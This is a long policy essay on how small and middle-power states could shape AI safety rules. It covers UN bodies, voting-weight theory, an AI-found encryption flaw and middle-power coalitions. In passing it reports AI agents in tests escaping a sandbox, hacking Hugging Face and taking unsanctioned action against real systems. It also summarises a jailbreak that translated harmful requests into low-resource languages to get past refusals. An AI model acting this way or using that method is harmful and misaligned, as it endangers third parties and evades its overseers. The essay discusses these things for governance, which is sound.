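# Giving small and medium nations a voice in AI safety policy

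## Who sets AI safety rules now, and which countries are missing

AI safety policy consists of the rules and official advice governments use to try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns general-purpose AI models, which a company trains once on a vast amount of data and other people then use for tasks ranging from homework to managing hospital records. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier AI models, and the companies that train them, called frontier developers, are nearly all American or Chinese. The rules for these companies come mostly from the United States, China and Europe, and other countries have so far had a small part in writing them.

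Other countries have an interest in those rules because the harms cross borders. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on the developer's choices about training data and safety tuning, but someone may produce the images wherever the model is available. A government such as Fiji's or New Zealand's then has to deal with the consequences of a decision it had no say in.

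### What the rules cover and where they apply

Most AI safety rules concern testing, incident reports or limits on use. Testing, or evaluation, means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before or after its release. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a state testing body, recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents (systems that act towards a goal with little supervision) taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Incident-reporting rules require a company to tell an authority when something goes badly wrong, much as airlines must. Limits on use forbid particular purposes and, in a few cases, particular abilities.

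Any of these can take the form of a guideline or a law. A guideline is official advice. Unlike a company that breaks a law, one that ignores a guideline faces no legal penalty, though it may damage its reputation or lose a government contract. Much of what governments have written is advice. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, none of which is home to a frontier developer, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law.

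A government can apply a rule where a company builds a model, where it sells the model, or where somebody uses it. Rules on building reach furthest, because training fixes a model's abilities and every product that runs on the model inherits them. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, applies at this stage. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places duties on the developers of such models concerning catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. California can do this because so many of the developers have offices there.

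A market-access condition is something a company must do before it may sell in a country. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of general-purpose models in the European market, wherever they trained the models, and heavier duties if a model carries "systemic risk". The leverage such conditions give depends on the size of the market, so New Zealand, with some five million people, has much less than the EU.

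Rules on use apply to the hospital, bank, employer or individual that uses a model. Even the smallest state can set them, because the users are on its territory. But by the time these rules apply, any dangerous ability is already in the model.

### Where the models come from

Very few states can regulate how advanced AI models are built, because most are built in the United States and China. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025. China had 15 percent, and all other countries together had 10 percent. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, compared with 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from everywhere else. Private firms produced 91 percent of these models, so companies mostly decide which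 safeguards to use and when a model is safe enough to release.

A few other places hold narrow but important positions in the supply chain. The Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips. Each company has at least 80 percent of the world market for its product. That gives their governments some influence, but not the power to inspect a model being trained in California or Hangzhou.

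Writers on the subject usually divide states without a frontier developer into middle powers and small states, though neither term has a settled meaning. A middle power is roughly a state with real economic or diplomatic weight. For AI, Schwab and colleagues define it as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. Kenya and Nigeria qualify under that definition because both are drafting demanding obligations for AI providers. France and Canada are borderline because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but those models fall short of the frontier in estimated computing power.

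A small state has little influence on its own. The UN's informal Forum of Small States sets the limit at about 10 million people, which includes New Zealand and every Pacific Island state except, on recent population estimates, Papua New Guinea. Singapore also falls under the limit but has far more influence on AI rules than its size would suggest, so population is at best a rough guide. Australia is a middle power by any of the usual definitions. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) treats the Pacific Island and Caribbean states as a separate type from the rest of the developing world. This seems right, because Tuvalu, unlike Brazil, cannot threaten to close a large market to a company.

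### The places where governments make the rules

Most binding rules are domestic, and these have been loosened or delayed. In 2026 the EU delayed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk uses by 16 months, though the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing scheme (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). China has interim measures on generative AI services and, since 2024, an AI Safety Governance Framework.

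International rule-making goes on in half a dozen places with overlapping membership and very different terms of entry.

Of these bodies, only the United Nations is open to every state by right. Its cultural and scientific agency, UNESCO, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. The General Assembly has since created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly forum for governments.

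The G7, a club of seven rich democracies, drew up a code for developers of advanced AI in the Hiroshima Process of 2023. It also has a reporting framework for the code, but its leaders did not mention the process in their texts at Évian in June 2026. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy economies, published AI principles in 2019. Non-members may adopt them, and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay have.

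A series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The fifth will be held in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, which lists its priorities as prosperity through AI and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Members of all six parliamentary groups in the Swiss lower house want the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit and work towards results that others can verify, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*.

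The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, has produced the only binding international treaty on AI. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members. Two years after it opened, only the EU, which is not a Council member, had ratified it, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio.

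Several governments also run AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models, and link them through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Technical standards bodies write the specifications for measuring AI systems. The main ones are the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency), ISO and IEC, which work together, and the engineers' association IEEE. An expert advisory body to the UN Secretary-General counted 3 AI standards from these organisations in 2018 and 117 by mid-2024 (*Governing AI for Humanity*, 2024). It also found that they had no agreed definitions of fairness, safety or transparency. A regulator that adopts one standard therefore cannot assume that "safe" means the same thing in another.

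Two newer groupings reflect the rivalry between the United States and China. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed the agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and that Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, has 24 signatories. Neither is mainly a safety body, but each new venue takes up the time of the few officials in a small foreign ministry who know about AI.

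### Counting who is missing

How many countries are missing depends on what counts as taking part. Voice, meaning a real part in making a rule, ranges from attending a meeting to speaking at it, helping to draft the text, voting on it, and helping to check whether others comply. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) want African, Asian, Latin American, Caribbean and Pacific countries to originate agreements rather than sit on the sidelines of meetings or sign what others have drafted.

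The UN brought all 193 member states into the Global Dialogue's first session in Geneva in July 2026, so the gap in representation has closed if measured by attendance alone.

Most of the commonly repeated figures measure endorsement of texts, and by that measure participation looks narrower. The United Nations advisory body examined seven initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the Council of Europe's drafting group, a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement of 2023, and the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. It found that 118 countries were party to none of them and seven were party to all. The 118 included 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Every state in the Western group was party to at least one.

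These numbers show only which countries were left out of the smaller clubs where the rich countries did their early work, up to May 2024. The seven countries with a full score are the members of the G7, and no other country could have scored seven, because only G7 ministers issue G7 statements. Several of the other initiatives were closed or by invitation, so a zero often means that a country was not invited. The advisory body also left out the UNESCO recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions on AI, which come from bodies with universal membership. The figure of 118 that the UN's scientific panel repeated in July 2026 comes from the same count, by way of the UN's trade and development body.

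*The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (Research ICT Africa, 2026) reported that more than 100 countries attended the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and 88 endorsed its declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 states, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Twelve of the 90 are African. Only six African states had been party to any of the seven earlier initiatives, so at least six of the twelve were newcomers. The same subtraction gives at least fourteen newcomers from the Asia-Pacific group and five from Latin America and the Caribbean. If New Delhi counts as an eighth initiative, the number of countries that have joined none falls from 118 to at most 93.

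That is progress, though Nigeria and South Africa did not endorse the text. Oceania is less well represented, with only Australia, New Zealand and Fiji on the list. Fiji is the only one of the fourteen Pacific Island countries that Okolo and Raji name.

The newcomers also committed to very little. The New Delhi text describes nearly everything in it as voluntary, and its one paragraph on security praises "industry-led voluntary measures". The United States, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed it, which suggests how few demands it makes. Its main subjects are access to AI, skills and growth. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) welcomes this focus, arguing that earlier high-level events had pushed aside many developing countries' priorities. The first summit in the developing world drew in more governments and moved the agenda towards what many of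 them wanted, but it produced no new safety obligation. It is hard to tell from one case whether wider participation was the reason, since the governments of rich countries had not produced binding obligations at the earlier summits either.

Countries are most obviously missing when rules are drafted. All 46 members of the Council of Europe worked on its AI treaty, together with the EU and eleven non-member states. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety* names the eleven as Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Five are Latin American, none is from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia, and only Australia is from Oceania. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, according to Schwab and colleagues, when the text was already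 final. Not every country that helped draft the treaty has signed it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* has no entry for Argentina, Australia or Costa Rica.

Almost nobody yet checks compliance. If the treaty takes effect, a Conference of the Parties will interpret it and monitor how members carry it out. Portfolio suggests that the prospect of this scrutiny is one reason governments have been slow to ratify. Checking a developer's claims about a frontier model is harder still, because it requires people who can test the model and a company that lets them. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess such models. It also found that even governments with that expertise mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

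## The case for giving every state a say

Many governments, and the UN's own advisory bodies, answer these gaps by asking for a place for every state wherever AI safety rules take shape. In practice that means the United Nations. The argument has five premises:

1. People in every country bear risks from frontier AI models.
2. People whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it.
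3. States are equal in law, so no people should have to rely on another state to speak for them.
4. Governments and people outside the present clubs know of harms that the members miss.
5. States keep rules better when they have helped to write them.

The claims about risk and affected people are not about states, so the argument depends on legal equality to get from "everyone should have a say" to "every state should have a seat". The claims about knowledge and compliance concern results, so a reader who rejects the moral part of the argument could still accept them.

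### Who bears the risk

Encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it, is a current test of whether AI risks reach everyone. According to CNA's *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI*, it protects card payments, hospital records, messaging apps and government communications. A bank in Suva depends on much the same methods as a bank in Chicago.

On 5 December 2026, two American frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of these methods while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, and according to OpenAI's posting of the text, neither company will publish its methods or the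 exact dates of discovery. Both say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the flaw.

The public had learned of the problem three days earlier, on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Bitcoin fell by nearly 14 percent the next day.

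Only partial information is public about which other governments knew by then, and since when. Britain's case is the clearest. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) does not give the date the centre was told, and Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

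Australia probably had notice too. According to Tin Tức's *Australia đẩy mạnh 'lá chắn' chống AI bẻ khóa*, its signals agency warned government departments, critical infrastructure operators and large firms on 2 December. A day later the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that Australia was talking closely with its partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If 2 December is the local date, the warning went out no later than 8 a.m. that day in Washington, so the Australian agency was very likely preparing it before the American agencies went public.

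The other cases are less clear. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026), official guidance issued on 5 December, mentions recent advances in AI but no briefing. New Zealand joined its four partners in a warning about AI-assisted hacking in June, according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026), so Washington could have briefed it through that channel. It is unclear whether or when Washington did so in this case.

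Governments outside the alliance seem to have known less. Germany's cybersecurity agency cited recent publications by AI companies and US agencies as the reason for its own warning, according to Deutschlandfunk's *BSI und US-Behörden raten wegen KI zu besserer Verschlüsselung* (2026). On 3 December, the European Commission's spokesman said that Europe shared the American concerns and assessment, according to Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). Yet *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU*, a report in the Serbian newspaper Kurir that relayed a Politico story, described EU governments as worried that the United States was not giving them full information, and officials as having to calm the public without reliable data. Meanwhile Matthew Prince, who runs the American internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed,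 as LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reported. A private American firm may therefore have known more than the German government. The Pacific Island states belong to no such alliance, so unless a partner passed something on, they found out from the news.

The usual objection to the premise about risk is that exposure varies. A country with few online services has less for an attacker to steal, and even the agencies that know the details see no immediate danger. But that country may also take longer to protect what it has. According to the Canadian guidance, replacing encryption takes years, and some older equipment cannot be updated at all. Britain reports that about 70 percent of its internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, while a small administration running old hardware bought abroad has to wait for its suppliers.

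Secrecy is a harder objection. Telling 193 governments how to attack cryptography in daily use would have been reckless, and the companies had good reason to tell few people. But keeping the method secret does not require one government to decide alone who gets a warning and when. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a state to tell others when an accident may affect them physically, and to give its time, place and nature. No treaty sets a comparable duty for dangerous discoveries by AI developers. All states could help write such a duty without any of them seeing a secret algorithm.

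At present the decision falls to officials whose first duty is to Americans. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, asked the companies to act in the best interest of "the American people and the world", but described the safety and prosperity of the American people as the administration's guiding star. Other countries have no way of influencing how Washington handles the next such matter, though nothing suggests that it has handled this one badly for them.

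### Whether being affected gives people a say

The second premise, which philosophers call the all-affected principle, is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, is an influential defence of the principle. Goodin points out that a group cannot settle who its members are by voting, because it would need a list of voters first, so most democracies use territory or history instead. He argues that these matter only because people who live near each other, or share a past, usually affect one another's interests. If so, membership should depend on whose interests are affected, and borders are only a rough guide to that.

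Applying the principle only to people whom a decision actually affects is circular, because who is affected depends on the outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes. Goodin therefore gives a say to everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for most decisions is nearly everybody on earth. He accepts this conclusion, and adds that if a worldwide electorate is out of reach, states should at least limit what they may do to outsiders or compensate them for it.

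The principle that everyone possibly affected by a decision should have a say in it seems too broad for most of politics. Few people think Tongans should vote on American school budgets. The principle fits AI safety better, because a widely available frontier model already reaches people in almost every country, so the group it might affect is not much larger than the group already exposed to it.

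Robert Nozick had raised the best-known objection decades earlier, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Four men propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice will affect all four deeply, but none of them has a right to vote on it. Being affected by a decision is therefore not enough to give someone a say in it. Defenders can answer that the decision is the woman's to make, whereas a developer that releases a model useful to criminals endangers people who never agreed to it, much as siting a chemical plant beside a village does. This answer works, but it narrows the principle to decisions that impose a risk of serious harm. New Zealand would then have a claim to be heard on the release of dangerous models, but not on how the United States subsidises its chip industry.

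Other philosophers prefer an all-subjected principle, which gives only people who must obey a law a right to help make it. Under this principle, New Zealanders have no right to help make California's Senate Bill 53, since it puts duties on developers, not on them. They may still have a claim against being harmed. In the Trail Smelter case, a tribunal in 1941 held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged farms in Washington State. The American farmers got compensation and limits on the fumes, but no vote on how to run the smelter.

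If compensation after the fact can put things right, affected states need good liability rules more than they need a say in advance. Compensation works for smoke, which has a traceable source and does damage that money can mostly repair. A court would find it much harder to trace a fraud or a cyberattack to one AI developer's safety decision, and no payment could repair a catastrophe. The case for a say in advance is therefore strongest for severe and irreversible harms, while an ordinary consumer claim is enough when a chatbot gives poor tax advice.

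### Equal states, unequal populations

The UN Charter is based on the "sovereign equality" of the organisation's members and gives each of them one vote in the General Assembly. Elsewhere, states have agreed to much less equal terms. Five countries can veto Security Council decisions. In the International Monetary Fund, votes roughly follow economic size, and the United States alone holds enough of them to block the largest decisions. Legal equality therefore does not guarantee an equal vote, but it does guarantee that a state takes on such terms only by consenting to them. No state outside Europe and California consented to the rules that now shape frontier models.

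Governments also represent their people imperfectly. Some silence the citizens they claim to represent, and giving every state a seat would include those governments. The likely alternative would represent those citizens worse, since a foreign government or company owes them even less. But anyone who relies on the all-affected principle should want people other than diplomats to take part too.

The most common complaint about one state, one vote is that it gives citizens of different countries unequal weight. New Zealand has 5.3 million people and China about 1.41 billion, or 266 times as many, so with equal votes each New Zealander has 266 times the voting weight of a Chinese citizen. Votes in proportion to population would remove that gap, but New Zealand would then have one vote for every 266 of China's, and little reason to take part.

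Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, worked out a middle course in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946). He asked how often one person's vote changes a result, which happens only when everyone else splits evenly. If N people each vote as though tossing a fair coin, the chance of an even split is about √(2/(πN)). Treating every resident as a voter, that is about 1 in 2,900 for New Zealand and 1 in 47,000 for China. China has about 266 times as many people, but a Chinese voter's chance is only about 16 times smaller, because the chance falls with the square root of the population. To give residents of both countries the same influence over a vote between states, China therefore needs about 16 times New Zealand's voting power.

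| Rule | Votes, New Zealand : China | Votes per head, New Zealander : Chinese citizen | Chance of swinging the result, New Zealander : Chinese citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 1 : 1 | 266 : 1 | 16 : 1 |
| By population | 1 : 266 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 16 |
| Penrose's square root | 1 : 16 | 16 : 1 | 1 : 1 |

On Penrose's measure, equal votes for each state favour the New Zealander as much as votes weighted by population favour the Chinese citizen, so population voting is not the neutral baseline that the complaint assumes. However, the measure assumes that people vote independently and at random, while real voters influence each other. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, compared this assumption with actual elections and found that large electorates produce close results less reliably than it predicts, which moves the fair weight back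 towards population. The measure also assumes that a government votes as most of its citizens wish, but China has no competitive national elections through which they could make it do so.

Equal votes can give a majority to states with a small share of the world's people. About half of the UN's 193 members have 10 million people or fewer. Ninety-seven such states make a majority of the membership, and together they could have at most 970 million people, under 12 percent of the world's population. A country could also gain votes by splitting. If New Zealand became two states of 2.65 million people each, together they would have twice its votes under the present rule, about 41 percent more under Penrose's rule, which weights votes by the square root of population, and no more if votes were proportional to population.

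On matters outside its own budget and organisation, the General Assembly can mostly only recommend, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. A coalition of tiny states could pass a resolution on frontier models, but neither China nor the United States would have to change anything. The ability of tiny states to outvote larger ones would be a serious objection to a world body with power to license models, but it has little force against the UN as it exists. The UN's limited power also limits what small states can gain from their votes.

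### What outsiders know and which rules they keep

The claim that outsiders know of harms that insiders miss has some experimental support. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) took harmful English requests that OpenAI's GPT-4 almost always refused, used a public translation service to put them into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, and translated the answers back. By trying several of these languages, they got harmful help for 79 percent of the requests. OpenAI had tested the model's safeguards most thoroughly in languages that most Zulu and Guarani speakers do not use at home. Developers have since released many newer models, so the figure does not describe today's systems. It does show how a model can be less safe in some languages when their speakers are missing from the testing, and that English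 speakers with a translation tool can exploit this weakness.

The same study also supports an objection. Researchers at an American university found the flaw involving Guarani, and their work did not depend on Paraguay having a seat at the UN. Good research and open reporting channels might bring in most of what outsiders know at far less cost than a conference of 193 governments. The reply is that researchers find what they think to look for, while health ministries and police forces see harms that nobody was studying. This is plausible, but it is a stronger argument for bringing in people with local knowledge, wherever they work, than for bringing in ambassadors.

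The best evidence that helping to make rules leads people to follow them comes from the laboratory. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman had students play a game in which each could cooperate or cheat, and let them vote on whether to penalise cheating. A computer then decided at random whether to follow the vote or impose a rule itself. People who vote for a penalty may be more cooperative to begin with, and the random step let the researchers separate that difference from the effect of choosing the rule. The same penalty raised cooperation more when the players had voted for it than when the computer imposed it.

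Findings about students may not apply to states, and the record of treaties is harder to interpret. Governments comply with most of the treaties they join, but *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that this is often because the treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway. Wider participation may make treaties less demanding, since each extra negotiator can have a clause removed. The New Delhi declaration, which is voluntary and widely endorsed, fits that pattern. Helping to draft a treaty also does not reliably lead a state to join it, as Australia helped draft the Council of Europe's AI treaty but has not joined.

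Whose compliance matters depends on the rule. Samoa's compliance with rules on training frontier models makes no difference, because nobody trains them there. But people can misuse models anywhere, so the premise about compliance is a good reason to include every state in rules on misuse, incident reports and warnings. For rules on how companies build models, it is mainly a reason to include the United States and China.

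### What the UN has set up

The UN route began with the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology that member states adopted in September 2024. It called for a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. In August 2025 the General Assembly created both through resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote. The resolution limits them to non-military uses of AI, which excludes many of the concerns of defence ministries.

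The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel must summarize existing research in an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it.

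To fill the panel, the Secretary-General held an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed them, and the Secretary-General proposed a list of 40 to the General Assembly. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, with the United States arguing that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

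Weighting the votes by population would not have changed the result in the United States' favour. The two countries that voted against have roughly 347 million people between them, a quarter of the population of China, which voted in favour. Under Penrose's rule, which weights each country by the square root of its population, their combined weight is a little over half of China's. But the outcome of the vote matters less than the fact that the United States is home to most frontier developers, and the panel depends on what those companies choose to publish.

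The panel's 40 members can come from at most 40 countries, so at least 153 states have no national on it. Oceania appears to have one member, Qinghua Lu, who works on responsible AI at Australia's national science agency. Lu serves as an expert and does not represent Australia, let alone Kiribati. The panel therefore informs Pacific states more than it represents them.

The panel delivered its preliminary report within five months of its appointment, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The report's figures on computing power and findings on testing expertise gave every delegation the same starting facts, which is of some use to a ministry with no AI analysts of its own. However, the report summarized published research, so it could not reveal anything that developers had withheld.

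The Dialogue gave every member state the right to speak on AI governance in a standing forum. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights and how to make national rules compatible. The resolution gave the Dialogue no power to negotiate a binding text. A second session is due in New York in 2027. The co-chairs' summaries of the discussion feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, due in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

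The Geneva talks settled who may attend but left the substance open. They set no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, gave no body the right to inspect a developer, and created no duty to warn other states. When the encryption weaknesses came to light five months later, neither Washington nor the companies had to tell the UN. Britain wanted action and turned to the G20, a group of large economies. Its transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, announced that the prime minister would press for international guardrails at the G20 summit in Miami and make them a key part of Britain's G20 presidency next year.

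### What it takes to use a seat

Even in a forum that could make rules, a small state would need enough delegates to take part. Delegates settle most of a text in informal drafting sessions, often several at once, before anyone votes. Suppose a conference runs five drafting groups in parallel. A delegation of fifteen can put three people in each, one to speak, one to draft and one to check with the capital. A delegation of two has to miss three of the groups, and by the time its members see what those groups agreed, reopening the text will annoy the other delegations.

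In *Unequal Actors in Equalising Institutions* (2013), the political scientist Diana Panke found that states with small missions and thinly staffed ministries take a much less active part in UN General Assembly negotiations, although their votes count the same. Their diplomats often receive no instructions on an issue because nobody in the capital covers it. Panke also found that small states do better when they concentrate on a few subjects and work through regional groups, as the Pacific Island states have long done.

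Travel costs are the easiest part to fix. The UN already runs a trust fund that helps the least developed countries and small island states take part in the Human Rights Council, and its climate science panel pays for experts from developing countries to attend meetings. A similar fund for the Global Dialogue would cost very little compared with what companies spend on AI. But it would need donors, who tend to have preferences about which delegates to support.

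Expertise takes longer to build. If the United States had briefed all 193 governments on the encryption weaknesses, a few dozen at most would have had cryptographers able to judge how serious the weaknesses were. The others would have had to choose whose judgment to trust. Britain got more from its briefing because its cyber agency has specialists who could confirm that the discovery was, in Whitehouse's words, "valid". A state without such specialists can still ask useful questions in Geneva, such as who will receive the next warning and how soon, but it cannot check the answers unless it shares experts with other states or borrows them from a larger one.

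## The case for coalitions of middle powers

Middle powers that cannot check a developer's claims alone can form a coalition to share the work, without waiting for all 193 UN members. The best-known advocate of such coalitions is Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who made the case at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. His speech was about world politics in general, and AI was one of several examples.

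Carney argued that the old order of agreed rules had ruptured and would not come back. Large powers now use tariffs, payment systems and supply chains as weapons. A country that negotiates alone with one of them negotiates from weakness, and such countries compete with each other to be the most accommodating. He proposed that middle powers act together, in different coalitions for different problems. On AI, he wanted like-minded democracies to cooperate so that none would have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the companies that own the largest data centres.

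Others have applied the argument to AI, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with LaForge and Orr in Project Syndicate, and researchers at Chatham House in London and the Brookings Institution in Washington. Their premise is that no middle power matters much alone, but that together these states have markets, chip-making equipment, talent, and neutral ground where rivals could have their models tested.

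Independence and safety are different goals, though advocates of coalitions often conflate them. A coalition could get every American model properly tested and leave Canada as reliant on those models as before, or it could end that reliance without making any model safer.

### What the members could bargain with

Customers are the most obvious asset middle powers can pool. If only Canada requires an independent test before a model can be released there, the developer can skip Canada and lose little. If twenty countries require it, skipping them all costs far more, and one test that all twenty accept is cheaper for the developer than twenty different ones. How big the combined market must be before a developer complies depends on what the members ask for.

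The chip supply chain gives a few states more leverage over AI developers, because developers have no alternative. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive coatings for those chips, and two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI processors need. If the Netherlands withheld new machines, plants in Taiwan would expand more slowly, Nvidia would have fewer AI chips to sell, and after a year or two developers in California would have less computing power than they had planned. Withholding maintenance would work faster, because machines already in use need regular servicing.

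The Netherlands has already used this power, at Washington's urging. Since 2019 it has not let ASML sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 it and Japan restricted some less advanced equipment as well. Using the same power against the United States would be much harder. The light source in ASML's machines comes from a subsidiary in San Diego, and the United States claims legal control over many foreign products that contain American technology, so Washington could block ASML from getting a component it needs. Cutting off chip equipment would also hurt the coalition's own citizens long before it made AI models safer, because the plants that make AI chips also make processors for phones and laptops.

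Attaching conditions to the supply of new chips would do less damage than cutting it off. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of each training run, and an inspector could check a sample of chips to see whether their snapshots match the declared runs. Somebody would also have to track the chips, so that nobody could train a model on an undeclared stock. States that control essential steps in chip-making could make such features a condition of supply, but they would need the cooperation of Taiwan, which relies on the United States for its defence.

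Talent is a weaker bargaining asset, because people can move. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the work behind modern AI in Montreal and Toronto, and many of their students went to American companies. A government cannot withhold researchers from Silicon Valley, but it can hire some of them to test models. Britain did so with its AI Security Institute, whose testers became good enough that American developers gave them models before release. Washington could still block this access despite the institute's expertise, and it did so until the Trump administration lifted the block in October 2026, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

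If the United States and China agreed on limits but neither trusted the other to check them, a third country could provide neutral ground by hosting a secure laboratory. Inspectors from agreed states would run agreed tests there and report only whether a model had passed, so neither rival would get the other's model. There is a precedent in arms control. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, a disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists to work out how seismic stations could detect underground nuclear explosions. Swedes chaired the group and Norway supplied its scientific secretary. Its methods became the basis of the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

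That precedent also suggests that neutral countries can do little by themselves. The network works, but the treaty is still not in force because the United States and China have signed it without ratifying it. The two governments also do not always want a go-between. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that their officials met directly on 20 September 2026 and promised more talks on AI safety. A laboratory in Singapore or Geneva would be useful only after such talks had produced something to verify.

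### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, made the largest attempt so far to turn these ideas into a coalition on AI safety. They launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and by mid-September the heads of several American developers were calling for slower development. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their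 products.

The text, which Stubb's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), fits on a page. It contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
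3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain thresholds of ability.

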